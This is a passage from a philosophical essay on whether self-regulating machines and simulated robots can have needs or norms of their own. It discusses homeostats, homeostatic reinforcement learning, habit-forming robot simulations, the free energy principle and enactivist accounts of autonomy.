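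Ultrastability falls a little short of what Di Paolo calls adaptivity, because an ultrastable system reacts only after a variable has crossed a limit. An animal that worked this way would need to react at limits well inside the lethal ones. A more serious problem is that Ashby's homeostat does not fit his own definition of an essential variable. A variable is essential to an animal because the animal dies if the variable goes too far, but Ashby simply chose the positions of the magnets as the homeostat's essential variables, and the machine is unharmed when a magnet reaches the end of its range.

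### The robot with swapped sensors

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo applied Ashby's scheme to single neurons in a simulated light-seeker, which in some cases recovered after he swapped its left and right sensors. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) describes the model as a minimal replication of a 1962 psychological experiment in which Taylor studied how a person adapts to inverted vision.

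The robots could recover because Di Paolo had evolved them for both steady neural firing and approaching lights. In robots that did both well, the two became linked, so failing to reach the light also disrupted the steady firing and set off the search for new connections.

On the regulation view, this robot needs steady firing, not light, because it senses and regulates its firing rates. Light is only a means to steady firing that evolution happened to provide. If the robot's neurons settled into steady firing while it still fled from lights, all its needs would be met. Froese and Ziemke treat this possibility as an objection, but a supporter of the view could accept it and add that animals also use stand-ins to regulate themselves. Rats, for example, will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

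However, the comparison does little to support the view that regulating internal variables is enough. Saccharin fools the rat only because the rat has a body that saccharin does not feed, so what guides the rat's behavior can differ from what it needs. The simulated robot has only its firing rates, so no such difference is possible.

### A definition of cognition without life

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who modelled the self-repairing cell, explicitly separated cognition from life in 2004. They called a system cognitive exactly when its sensations trigger actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint. They thought sensation and action could be separated only in analysis, because each action changes what the system senses next, and they located cognition in the whole loop. They deliberately left "viability constraint" vague so that the definition could extend metaphorically to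 nonliving things.

Bourgine and Stewart's example is an imaginary robot that must keep moving about on a table without falling off. As long as it manages this by sensing and acting, it is cognitive by their definition. It does not produce itself, so they concluded that cognition does not require autopoiesis. They thought their model cell showed that autopoiesis does not require cognition either, because the cell produces itself but does nothing that could sensibly be called sensing or acting. Bourgine (2010) later restated both claims and argued that autopoiesis alone does not characterize life, so a definition of life must also include cognition. The table robot would then meet the requirement for cognition but not the one for autopoiesis.

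Froese and Ziemke were replying to this example when they discussed an arbitrary rule to stay on one half of the table. Under such a rule, the robot would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to it. Building the rule into the robot's controller would not help, in their view, because the rule would still have come from the experimenter.

This reply works well against the rule about the middle of the table, and equally well against the rule about not staying still, since rest does a robot no harm. But a fall could smash the robot, whatever the experimenter thinks about falling. The definition is too permissive because it ignores this difference between the constraints. The example is still awkward for Bourgine and Stewart, because a robot that stood still in the middle of the table would never fall. This robot is in danger only because its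 designer requires it to keep moving.

Froese and Ziemke also object that, even if a constraint did come from the system itself, the definition would not require the system to measure how well it was meeting that constraint. They further object that Bourgine and Stewart count any interaction as an action if it affects the nearby environment or changes the system's relation to it, so a gust of wind that pushed the robot across the table would qualify.

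A supporter of the regulation view can repair both faults by adopting Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity and requiring the system to monitor and correct its own drift. It is still disputed whether a system must produce itself to be adaptive. Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi, whose work on chemical autopoiesis Froese and Ziemke discuss, broadly accepted Bourgine and Stewart's definition of cognition but refused to separate cognition from self-production. They held that even minimal cognition requires a system that constitutes its own identity and interacts with its environment.

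### Reward as the reduction of drive

The most exact version of the regulation view comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Usually the designer attaches reward to a task, such as winning a game. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin instead derived reward from the state of the body in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

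They begin with a set point for each internal variable. The drive, written here as *d*, is the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive. Keramati and Gutkin allow several ways of measuring the distance. The simplest is ordinary Euclidean distance, the straight line between two points. For a body with two variables, energy and temperature, and set points of 100 and 37,

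*d* = √[(100 − energy)² + (37 − temperature)²].

Suppose the body has an energy of 60 and a temperature of 40. Its drive is √(40² + 3²), or about 40.1. A meal raises its energy to 80 without changing its temperature, so the drive falls to √(20² + 3²), or about 20.2. The reward for eating is the difference, 19.9.

If the body cooled to 37°C instead of eating, the drive would fall only from 40.1 to 40.0. The meal is therefore worth nearly 180 times as much as cooling, because a unit of energy and a degree of temperature count equally. If each degree counted as much as ten units of energy, the drive would start at 50, and the meal would lower it by 13.9 and cooling by 10. In a robot, the engineer has to choose how much each variable counts.

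Rewarding the *change* in drive has a useful consequence. A robot that simply earned points for every meal could do well by starving itself first. Here, letting the energy fall is punished by as much as the later meal rewards, so the robot gains nothing by the detour. Reinforcement learners also usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor *g* between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If *d*₀ is the drive at the start and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the discounted rewards add up to

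*d*₀ − (1 − *g*)(*d*₁ + *g**d*₂ + *g*²*d*₃ + …).

The agent cannot change its initial drive, *d*₀, so it earns the most reward by keeping later drives as small as it can. Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking reward is equivalent to staying close to the set points.

The theory also covers behaviour that prevents a deviation before it happens. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and after repeated injections rats begin to counteract the fall when they meet signals that an injection is coming. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in a simulation, where the agent learned to respond to the signal because doing so kept its later drive down. This is closer than the homeostat to what Di Paolo asked for, since the agent acts before a variable leaves its limits.

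### Moving the set point

Now let the engineer change the set point for energy from 100 to 20 and leave everything else alone.

| Energy set point | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.1 | 20.2 | +19.9 |
| 20 | 40.1 | 60.1 | −20.0 |

The machine now learns to avoid the meal it used to seek, although the meal affects its parts just as it did before. The battery gains the same charge, and the motors can run for just as long on it. One number in the machine's memory has changed, and this has changed what counts as success or failure. This is the rule about the middle of the table in a form that a working robot could implement.

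There is evidence that homeostatic reinforcement learning is a good way to build robots, and the example does not show otherwise. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues noted in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024) that earlier studies had kept to small problems, and they used deep neural networks to handle larger ones. They compared several definitions of reward from the literature and got the best results by defining it as the change in drive. In two test environments, the trained agents' behavior varied with their internal state. An agent that learned from images came to pick out the parts of a scene that mattered to its survival there.

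Yoshida and colleagues did not have to specify each of these behaviours, which supports the claim that regulating a few internal variables can organize an agent's whole behaviour. But this does not help settle whether the agent has needs, because the same method would presumably train an agent to keep its variables just as skilfully near a set point that did it no good.

### What engineers now claim

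Two papers from 2026 treat internal regulation as a way to build better artificial agents, but neither claims that it gives a machine needs of its own.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) defines interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, for machines by its function rather than by the physical origin of the signal. Battery charge, heat and motor strain can all qualify, as can statistics about how often an agent's predictions fail, so software without a body could have interoception. The signal must represent the machine's condition relative to its limits and influence what the machine does, so merely recording it is not enough.

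Candia-Rivera lists four requirements that researchers can measure:

- The agent keeps accurate estimates of its own internal variables.
- These variables stay within bounds when something disturbs them.
- The agent tracks its own uncertainty, and the uncertainty alters how it learns, explores or decides.
- The agent changes its subgoals when its internal state goes off course, instead of relying only on a reward that somebody else defined.

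In his equations, the agent receives a penalty when its internal variables leave their preferred ranges. Each variable has a weight, and the penalty need not be the same on both sides of the range, since too much heat may matter more than too little. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much internal regulation counts relative to the task.

He suggests that this arrangement may prevent success at a task from compensating for severe internal instability. Subtracting a penalty doesn't guarantee that. If delivering a parcel adds 50 to the reward and draining the battery subtracts 30, a robot with λ = 1 still gains 20, so it drains its battery. To rule this out, the designer would have to make the penalty grow without limit near the point of breakdown, or forbid the robot to approach that point. The designer could also set λ to zero, which would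 make the robot ignore its battery.

The internal state can also affect how an agent chooses among actions. In one scheme, an agent in poor condition sticks more closely to what has worked before. In another, it takes more chances, as an animal may when food is scarce. There are biological precedents for both, and Candia-Rivera leaves the choice to the designer.

He sides with the enactivists on the philosophical question. He writes that embodied AI lacks genuine concern, that designers impose its objectives from outside, and that its purposes are ultimately metaphorical. He uses "meaning" only in an operational sense, for engineered forms of relevance. A defender of the regulation view could use his four requirements as a test for needs, but he does not offer them as one.

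Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, approach the matter from reinforcement learning, a field Richard Sutton helped to found. They ask separately whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses come from the agent or from outside, two questions that the word "norms" tends to merge. They then apply both questions to the main methods of AI.

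| Method | Does the system evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do its standards come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No, it depends on labels that people supply | The labels |
| Symbolic planning | Only by checking whether it has reached a stated goal | Goals fixed in advance |
| Set-point control | Yes, by its present distance from the target | A target or cost that somebody specifies |
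| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by what its actions lead to over time | A reward function that somebody specifies |
| Intrinsic motivation | Yes, often by its own progress in learning | Less rigidly fixed in advance |

Rafiee and Sutton use "intrinsic motivation" for methods that reward an agent for, for example, getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings. They think such methods come closer to an agent-centred standard, but that no artificial agent yet has full autonomy in the enactive sense, with norms that arise from its own organization.

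They put large language models in the top row because the models learn by imitating text that people wrote. That fits the first stage of training. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement, and to that extent the models belong further down the table, though the standard they are trained to meet still comes from someone else.

Rafiee and Sutton do not classify homeostatic reinforcement learning. Judged by their two questions, its agents evaluate themselves more fully than a thermostat does, because they learn how their actions will affect them later. But the designer chooses their set points, as with a thermostat. The regulation view amounts to the claim that self-evaluation is enough. Rafiee and Sutton admire reinforcement learning, but they don't make this claim.

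### Limits that nobody chooses

A defender of the regulation view can answer the charge that the bounds are arbitrary by distinguishing the set point a machine steers by from the limit past which it stops working. An engineer can choose any set point, but the limit depends on the battery, the motors and the circuits. If a robot needs 50 units of energy to get through the night and its set point is 20, it will stop before morning, however close to its set point it was at dusk. The defender can say that this robot regulates itself badly without asking what the engineer wanted.

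An animal's regulation can also stop serving its needs, as the robot's did when the engineer moved the set point. A rat with damage to a particular part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, may stop eating and starve with food in front of it. The rat still needs food, even though its regulation no longer makes it eat.

This is a good answer, but it changes the view. If the rat still needs food when none of its regulation is directed at getting food, then the need comes from the limit and not from the regulation. But many things have limits, including car engines, which seize up without oil. To avoid saying that cars have needs, the defender has to combine the two ideas and say that a system needs something if it regulates its own condition and would lose the ability to do so without that thing.

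The combined definition sorts the cases fairly well. The car has no needs, because it does not regulate its own condition. The injured rat needs food and the robot needs charge, wherever its set point lies. The table robot has no need to stay on one side, since it regulates itself equally well on the other. The homeostat needs electricity, but it does not need its magnets near the centre. However, who set the bounds now matters, because only bounds that nobody sets count. Whether it matters that an engineer indirectly fixed the limit by choosing the battery is a separate question.

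Barandiaran (2003) had defined a similar position in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*. He calls an agent's behaviour autonomous if the agent keeps its essential variables within viability constraints by modulating its interaction with the environment. He thinks this yields a natural account of what behaviour is for. His definition also makes the regulating process "hierarchically decoupled" from the metabolic processes that construct the body. This does not make the metabolism optional, because a process can be decoupled from a metabolism only where there is one. The definition therefore does not by itself supply a norm for a machine without a metabolism.

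In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose giving robots limits of a more bodily kind. They observe that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself, as organisms do through homeostasis. They suggest making robots vulnerable, rather than tougher as engineers usually do, by giving them soft bodies that can tear and sensors throughout the material that register strain and damage. They hope that such a machine might, under certain conditions, develop something equivalent to feelings.

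This was only a proposal for a robot, so it offers no evidence about feelings, but it does improve the reply about arbitrary bounds. Even if an engineer programmed the robot to ignore or even seek tears, a tear would still weaken the material, so the robot would have something to lose that did not depend on a number in its memory.

Enactivists will answthat vulnerability is not the same as precariousness. Unlike a mouse, a soft robot left in a drawer will still exist next year. Defenders of the regulation view can reply that only the robot's material lasts, since it stops regulating when its battery runs down. At this point in the argument, both sides agree that some bounds are arbitrary and others are not, but they disagree about whether a system's activity must keep the system in existence or only keep it working.

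Rafiee and Sutton end by asking what self-maintenance should mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates. Battery state fits the combined definition well, because a robot can monitor its charge and renew it. Hardware integrity is nearer to what Man and Damasio have in mind, but a robot that can avoid damage usually cannot repair it. An agent might also have to work to keep its learned competence, the least familiar candidate, because a neural network that goes on learning can lose old skills and even the ability to acquire new ones. But a stored network keeps its skills as long as nobody trains it, so this agent would be safest if it stopped learning, whereas an organism dies if it stops all activity.

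## The case that self-sustaining behaviour could take the place of metabolism

A habit tends to fade unless someone exercises it, whereas a stored network keeps its skills while idle. Some enactivists have built a theory on this difference. They still hold that an individual must produce itself and be able to fail, but they no longer think it has to be a body. It could be a pattern of behaviour that lasts only as long as an agent keeps repeating it. If they are right, a machine could have norms of its own without a metabolism.

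Di Paolo proposed in 2003 that self-sustaining behaviour could take the place of metabolism. Engineers might not be able to give robots life, he wrote, but they could give them the means to acquire a way of life, by which he meant habits. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) presents the proposal as a way round a practical obstacle. Froese and Ziemke had asked for a machine that generates its own identity, but engineers have found it hard to build one that does so physically. They could aim instead for a machine whose behaviour organizes itself. Such a machine would not need anything like the living microbes that power EcoBot-II.

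### Sensorimotor autonomy

Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran give the fullest account in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). They apply the definition of autonomy that enactivists use for cells to the loop of sensing and moving. An agent has sensorimotor autonomy if the processes behind its behaviour, which occur in its brain, muscles and surroundings, form a closed and precarious network.

Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of drinking coffee every morning. Certain neural connections lead a person to reach for the jar at breakfast. Doing so strengthens those connections and also keeps coffee in the house. Di Paolo and colleagues write that a habit "calls" for its exercise, and that exercising it makes it more durable. In a passage quoted in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* (2020), they also observe that when several movements would serve a goal equally well, people prefer the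 habitual one.

Smoking works in the same way, although it damages the smoker's body. The example matters to the theory because the conditions that sustain the habit clearly differ from those that keep the smoker alive. A habit has something like a viability set of its own. It can recur only if the surroundings stay regular enough and the agent repeats it often enough, without varying it so much that it becomes something else.

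A network of habits can have conditions of viability beyond those of the individual habits. Suppose a violinist's daily practice keeps her good enough to play in a weekly quartet, and the quartet keeps her practising. If the quartet breaks up, she may practise less, until her fingering is too poor for any other quartet to take her. Her metabolism is unaffected, but the network of habits can no longer recover. The point at which recovery becomes impossible depends on how her habits support one another.

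Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that situations matter to an agent partly for what they contribute to "the stability and coherence of a sensorimotor repertoire". Inverting goggles, like those in the experiment that inspired Di Paolo's robot with swapped sensors, do the wearer no bodily harm, but they disrupt reaching, pouring and walking at once, so the wearer has something to put right. In *The sense of agency* (2017), Di Paolo and Buhrmann similarly argue that an act is the agent's own because it helps maintain the organization that made the act possible.

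According to *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022), *Sensorimotor Life* and related work hold that a habit is roughly to behaviour what the autopoietic cell is to life. This account doesn't mention chemistry, so an engineer could try to build such a habit.

### A robot that forms habits

In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) simulate a robot whose habits sustain themselves. They compare a habit to a path across a meadow. People walk where the grass is thin, and their walking keeps it thin. Similarly, the robot's behaviour changes its controller in ways that make the robot more likely to repeat that behaviour.

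At any moment the robot is in a sensorimotor state, which consists of its sensor readings and motor settings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has two such numbers, so its state is a point in a square, and its behaviour traces a line through the square. The controller works as follows:

1. As the robot moves, the controller records "nodes". Each node stores a sensorimotor state, the direction and speed at which that state was changing, and a weight that starts at 0. The controller adds nodes only where it has few already.
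2. A node begins to influence the motors 10 time units after the controller records it. Without the delay, the robot's latest movement would outweigh everything it had done before.
3. When the robot returns to a similar state, the nodes nearby make its motors change as they changed the last time. They also pull the robot toward the states they recorded, so a robot that has strayed a little from its usual track drifts back to it.
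4. The controller averages the effects of all the nodes and gives more say to those that are close and heavy.
5. Every node loses weight steadily and regains it whenever the robot's state comes near.

The last rule makes a pattern depend on its own repetition. If *w* is a node's weight and *c* is its closeness to the robot's present state, then

rate of change of *w* = −1 + 10*c*.

Closeness, *c*, is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state and falls off steeply with distance. The node gains weight only while *c* is above 0.1. By Egbert and Barandiaran's formula, the robot must come within about 0.054 of the recorded state for this to happen, roughly a twentieth of the range of one sensor. A node can hold its weight if the robot spends a tenth of its time in exactly the recorded state. A node that the robot never revisits has half its original influence after about 440 time units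 and a tenth after about 1,180.

In the first experiment, the robot moved along a line with a light at its centre. For 20 time units an outside program drove it back and forth on one side of the light. When the controller took over, the robot kept moving back and forth at about the same distance, speed and width. At time 35, Egbert and Barandiaran moved it back to where it had started, and it soon resumed the same movement. This shows that a pattern can recover from a disturbance, but it is not evidence that the pattern maintains itself. By time 35 even a node that the robot had never revisited would have lost only about 4 per cent of its influence, so the robot could have been relying on nodes that had barely weakened.

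The second experiment is better evidence. Egbert and Barandiaran trained a robot with two wheels and two light sensors for 100 time units to approach a light directly, approach it in a weaving line, or avoid it. They then moved the robot to a random place every 50 time units. In each case it kept doing what it had learned, including the weaving. The behaviour lasted longer than the nodes would have remained effective without reinforcement, so the robot's own movements must have been renewing them.

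The third experiment involved no training. The controller began with 5,000 nodes generated by random walks, and the robot still settled into repeated patterns, such as circling the light in a square with rounded corners. One robot had five such patterns, and where it started determined which one it settled into. The patterns were not always permanent. Another robot turned in tight loops that moved slowly toward the light until it reached states where different nodes controlled its movement.

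Egbert and Barandiaran emphasize that a habit includes the robot's body, its surroundings and the repeated movement as well as the nodes. They write that if something prevents the movement, the nodes fade and the habit ceases to exist. They infer this from the rule by which nodes lose weight and do not test it in an experiment. Their equations support a weaker conclusion. Because the controller takes an average, a node's effect depends on how heavy it is compared with its neighbours. If all the nodes in a region have the same weight and fade together, they will steer the robot exactly as before. A neglected habit therefore disappears mainly when the robot does something else in similar states and lays down heavier nodes there.

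Real habits may work this way, since people who gave up smoking years ago sometimes start again. But it makes the habit less precarious than a cell, which falls apart even when nothing competes with it.

### What the free energy principle is meant to add

Kiverstein and colleagues accept sensorimotor autonomy as a real property of agents and think it would give an artificial agent a perspective from which things matter. But they think it still lacks a formal model. The enactive definition is only verbal, and a simulation such as Egbert and Barandiaran's shows how one mechanism behaves but doesn't give the general conditions any agent would have to satisfy. They hope to provide a formal model using the free energy principle.

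The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed this principle from the observation that anything that preserves its organization must keep returning to a limited range of states. Human body temperature stays near 37°C, and fish stay in water. Sensory states outside the usual range are improbable for such a system, and Friston calls this improbability surprise, defined as −log *p* for a state with probability *p*. With base-2 logarithms, a state that occurs nine times in ten has a surprise of 0.15, and one that occurs once in a hundred has a surprise of 6.6. A system generally can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause in its environment. But it can calculate free energy, a quantity that is never less than the surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. The system can lower free energy by adjusting its internal states to fit its surroundings,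 or by acting to bring about the sensory states it expects, which Friston calls active inference. According to the principle, every system that preserves its organization can be described as minimizing free energy.

The principle applies very widely, even to two pendulums on the same beam. They gradually come to swing in time, and the mathematics can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference and contrast it with the "adaptive" kind, in which a system chooses among sequences of actions by the free energy it expects from each. Such a system favours actions that lead to outcomes it prefers or reduce its uncertainty.

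Kiverstein and colleagues describe a closed network using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that stands between a system and its surroundings, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the system by also knowing the state of the surroundings. Each process in the network has its own blanket. Process A enables process B if what A does keeps B's sensory states within the range B needs. If B does the same for A, the loop is closed. Kiverstein and colleagues call this only a sketch and leave the equations to later work.

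Kiverstein and colleagues offer a simulation by Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley as a proof of concept for sensorimotor autonomy. It models a bacterium that either runs forward or tumbles to a new direction. The simulated bacterium tumbled while it was learning from tumbling, and ran when it expected running to take it up the chemical gradient. The simulation seems to show only the adaptive half of sensorimotor autonomy, since the agent adjusts what it does according to how well it is doing. Nothing in their description suggests that running and tumbling would disappear if the agent stopped, and the modellers gave it the preference for rising gradients.

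Di Paolo, Thompson and the cognitive scientist Randall Beer object that the free energy principle misdescribes self-production. Friston and others had treated a system that holds together over time as autopoietic, or close to it. But a crystal that forms in a saturated solution organizes itself and holds together for years without continuing to produce the processes that formed it. The objection also applies to boundaries, because a cell makes its membrane, while the mathematics assumes that the Markov blanket exists.

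Kiverstein and colleagues answer a version of this objection from other critics by arguing that their loop of blankets captures self-production, because each process keeps the others going. But they start with processes that already exist and already have ranges they need to stay within. They describe how these processes could preserve one another, but not how they could make one another. This is incomplete as a general account of self-production, though it may be enough for habits, which don't manufacture their parts as cells do.

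Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer's second objection concerns history and bears more directly on habits. The mathematics assumes that a system settles into a steady state, in which the long-run probability of each of its states is constant. Forming a habit changes those probabilities. Someone who learns to drive does things every day that they could not do before, and the old pattern of probabilities does not come back. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that in a class of simple systems the principle's assumptions hold only if agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. This conflicts with the enactivist view that an agent must be able to alter the relation from its own side.

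Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the models are idealizations. A real agent can depart from a steady state for a time while the model still describes its behaviour over the long run, just as exploring can raise free energy now and lower it later. This is a fair defence of the principle as a modelling tool. It is less convincing as a defence of using the principle to explain how an agent acquires a habit, as they want to do, because the model would be least accurate during that process.

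### Does a lapsed habit harm anyone?

When a smoker quits, a self-sustaining pattern ends and the smoker is better off. If the end of the habit is bad for anything, it must be bad for the habit itself, but hardly anyone thinks that people who quit should feel sorry for the habit.

Egbert and Barandiaran recognise that habits can harm the agent that has them, and they leave open whether autonomy requires only one habit or a community of habits that regulate one another. Someone who takes the second view can say that the individual is the network of habits, so losing one habit may be good or bad for it, as the death of a cell may be good or bad for an animal. A person with severe dementia can lose the ability to dress, cook and find the way home while their heart and liver still work well, and this seems to be a loss for that person.

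The example of the person with dementia is good evidence that a person's norms go beyond staying alive. It can't show that such norms would exist without a living body, because the person has a living body, and feelings too. The robot in the 2014 simulation has several habits, but nothing in the results suggests that any of them depends on another, so it is not yet an example of a network with norms.

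The meadow path is a harder case for the theory than the smoker. Like the thermostat in the polar hut, the path strictly meets the test for being closed and precarious, since walking keeps the ground bare and the bare ground keeps people walking there. Yet when the path grows over, only the walkers are worse off. A defender of the theory has to find something that a habit has and the path lacks, and the obvious candidate is adaptivity.

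In the simulation, however, a fading habit's nodes lose weight and so influence the robot less. The habit therefore has the least effect on behaviour when it most needs exercise. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires a response that counters the decline as the system nears the limit of its viability. The pull toward familiar states corrects small departures from the track, but it does not strengthen as the habit nears extinction. A smoker's craving is closer to what the definition requires, because it can grow for hours after the last cigarette. An engineer could imitate this with nodes that pull harder for a while as they lose weight. Egbert and Barandiaran say they have not yet explored the adaptivity of habits in detail.

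### Whose stakes are they?

Even an adaptive habit might have stakes only in an observer's view. Egbert and Barandiaran sorted the robot's movements into five groups by comparing plots by eye, so they decided where one habit ended and the next began. They also chose the rate at which nodes lose weight. If they had set it to zero, the robot could have gone on circling its light in much the same way, but the circling would no longer have kept anything in existence. The habit's precariousness depends on one number, which is uncomfortably like the set point in a homeostatic robot's memory.

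The classification of the robot's movements is the lesser worry, because whether a movement renews the nodes that cause it does not depend on how anyone classifies it. An experimenter could test this by blocking the movement and watching the weights. The rate of forgetting is a more serious worry, because a programmer set it. A defender can answer that brains also forget at some rate, which evolution set and the animal did not choose, and that what matters is how the system works now. Changing the robot's rate would then resemble changing an animal's biochemistry, after which its needs really would be different. But an animal forgets because of what its body is made of, while the simulated robot forgets because a line of code subtracts from its weights.

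In a more basic reply, the defender agrees with Jonas that a metal robot has nothing at stake, but argues that the individual in question is the habit, a pattern of behaviour that exists only as long as something keeps enacting it. On this reading, Jonas's own criterion supports the view that the habit has something at stake.

Not every enactivist would accept this. Kiverstein and colleagues end by conceding that a model of sensorimotor autonomy may not have that autonomy itself, and that an agent might need a material body made of self-organizing processes. They also report an argument by Froese and Shigeru Taguchi that a simulated agent acts only as if it had norms, because its existence does not result from anything it does.

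The reply also has to allow for interruptions. People keep their habits while they sleep, and many can still ride a bicycle after years without one, so a habit must include some lasting trace as well as the activity. In a brain, the trace is living tissue that the body has to maintain even during sleep, whereas in the simulated robot it is a list of numbers that change only while the program runs. A robot built this way could lose a habit by behaving differently, but not by running out of power, because the numbers would stay the same. Its habits could give it a need for charge only if they kept fading while it was switched off.

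## The case that self-maintenance creates no norms

Enactivists disagree about whether the thing that must sustain itself is a body or a pattern of behaviour, but they agree that anything that sustains itself precariously has something at stake. Some critics accept that a cell keeps itself going and could fail, but deny that this makes anything good or bad for the cell. Others agree that it does, but argue that less follows from this than enactivists suppose.

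### Avoiding death and valuing life

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds only proscriptive norms in enactivists' most precise definitions. Such norms rule out some options without ranking the rest, as a speed limit gives a driver no reason to prefer one legal speed to another. On the enactivist definitions, an organism's basic value is to persist as what it is. States that threaten its viability are bad, and all other states are equally acceptable.

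In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch chose viability as the norm because they rejected the idea that organisms are optimal solutions to problems posed by their environment. If an organism only has to stay viable, many ways of living will do. Weber and Varela later described self-production as self-affirmation, which seems to be a stronger claim, because a system can value nothing and still have a limit beyond which it ceases to exist.

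Weber and Varela relied on Jonas's link between precariousness and concern to get from the limit to the value. Barrett questions whether precariousness can support that step. Someone could know that a system would end if its activity stopped and still not know whether ending would be a loss for the system.

An adaptive cell, in Di Paolo's sense, responds to its own decline. Adaptivity can turn an all-or-nothing norm into a graded one, but only if there is already a norm. Suppose two bacteria have the same sensors and both detect that their reserves are falling. One swims toward food, and the other, whose connections are reversed, swims away from it. Both cells distinguish getting better from getting worse, and both act on the difference. To call the first response correct and the second a malfunction, one must already think that survival is better for the cell.

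An enactivist can reply that the reversed cell would not last long. That explains why the cells people find are adaptive, but not why adaptive behavior is correct. The pebbles on an old beach are mostly hard because the soft ones have worn away, and nobody concludes that hardness is good for a pebble. This result would not surprise Froese and Ziemke, since they ground the basic norm in constitutive autonomy, but the original doubt was whether constitutive autonomy can create a norm at all.

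Barrett's own objection is that adaptivity leaves the norm as negative as before. The bacterium in the earlier example died when its energy reserve fell to 20 units, and Di Paolo's definition requires a response only near that level. If 60 and 80 units are both far from danger, neither is better than the other. Barrett adds that, by Di Paolo's definition, whatever the cell does in this safe region does not seem to count as behaviour. The cell may come out of a crisis better equipped than before, but only by luck, because its response was directed at recovery and not at improvement.

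A defender could reply that every step away from the edge is an improvement, so 80 is better than 60. This ranks the states, but it makes maximum safety the ideal, and animals give up safety whenever they play, explore or breed. Barrett strongly doubts that a norm of mere persistence can explain enjoyment and creativity. Enactivists have proposed that an organism may contain several selves, such as networks of habits. Barrett grants that this makes the theory richer, but each self still values only its own persistence.

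Enactivists also cannot simply add positive norms, because these seem to conflict with autonomy. If one life is better than another by some standard other than the organism's own persistence, enactivists have to find a source for that standard that is still the organism's own. Barrett suggests they may have to revise their basic concept of value.

His main conclusion would not rule out needs in machines. A machine that produced and regulated itself would have dangers to avoid, even if it had nothing to hope for, and to need food is largely to need to avoid a danger. The doubt about precariousness is more serious. If a limit gives a system no reason to stay within it, then making robots easier to damage, as Man and Damasio recommend, does not give them anything to lose.

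### Organisms that destroy themselves

If persistence is the basic value, an organism that regularly brings about its own death is hard to explain. A moth that flies into a flame does not pose this problem, because the theory can call the act a mistake, which presupposes a norm.

The octopus is harder to explain. In many species, the female stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. In experiments published in 1977, Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, which lie between the eyes and the brain, from females that had laid eggs. They stopped brooding, began to eat again and lived much longer. The octopus's body therefore actively causes the fast. Many bacteria also have mechanisms that kill an infected cell before the virus can finish copying itself and spread to neighbouring cells. But an infected cell would often have died anyway, so the octopus is the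 clearer example.

Di Paolo's definition requires an adaptive system to correct its decline only in some circumstances, so an octopus that fasts while guarding her eggs still qualifies. But during the fast, her own regulation drives her toward the edge of her viability set, the range of states in which she can survive. If staying away from that edge is the only standard, a mother that deserts her eggs to look for crabs does better than one that guards them.

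An enactivist could accept this and say that the fast is bad for the octopus and good for her young. This is reasonable, but if she can also guard the eggs well or badly, it requires another source of norms. Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, concede that enactivists have to say more about norms unrelated to avoiding death, and suggest looking for further processes of self-generation partly separate from metabolism. Habits are an obvious candidate, but an octopus that broods only once has no habit of brooding to sustain.

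Jonas's remark that life is not about permanence helps more. Guarding eggs belongs to the octopus's way of life, even if it shortens the animal's life. But the enactive argument was persuasive about the cell because it used a simple standard, whether a part helps keep the whole in existence. If the standard is a way of life rather than survival, the argument from self-production no longer determines what counts as doing well. Many biologists would then appeal to natural selection, which is a source of norms outside the individual's present organization.

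The octopus example suggests that some norms do not come from self-maintenance, though it does not show that self-maintenance creates none. A machine that did not act to preserve itself might therefore still have norms of another kind.

### The observer's purposes

Maturana went further than Barrett and denied that organisms have purposes of any kind. Villalobos and Ward (2014), in *Living Systems*, revive his position and use it against Thompson and Varela. They first address the idea that living things determine themselves, for which Thompson had contrasted a cell with a bank machine, which people control from outside. Maturana thought that *every* physical system determines what happens in it. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the playing, but the recorder's structure determines that it plays music rather than washing clothes. Sugar likewise triggers swimming in a bacterium,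 and the bacterium's structure determines how it swims. In this sense, the bank machine is as self-determining as the cell.

Thompson could answer that a cell also makes the structure that determines its responses, while a factory made the bank machine's. That difference is real, but it is a difference in self-production, so self-determination adds nothing to the argument.

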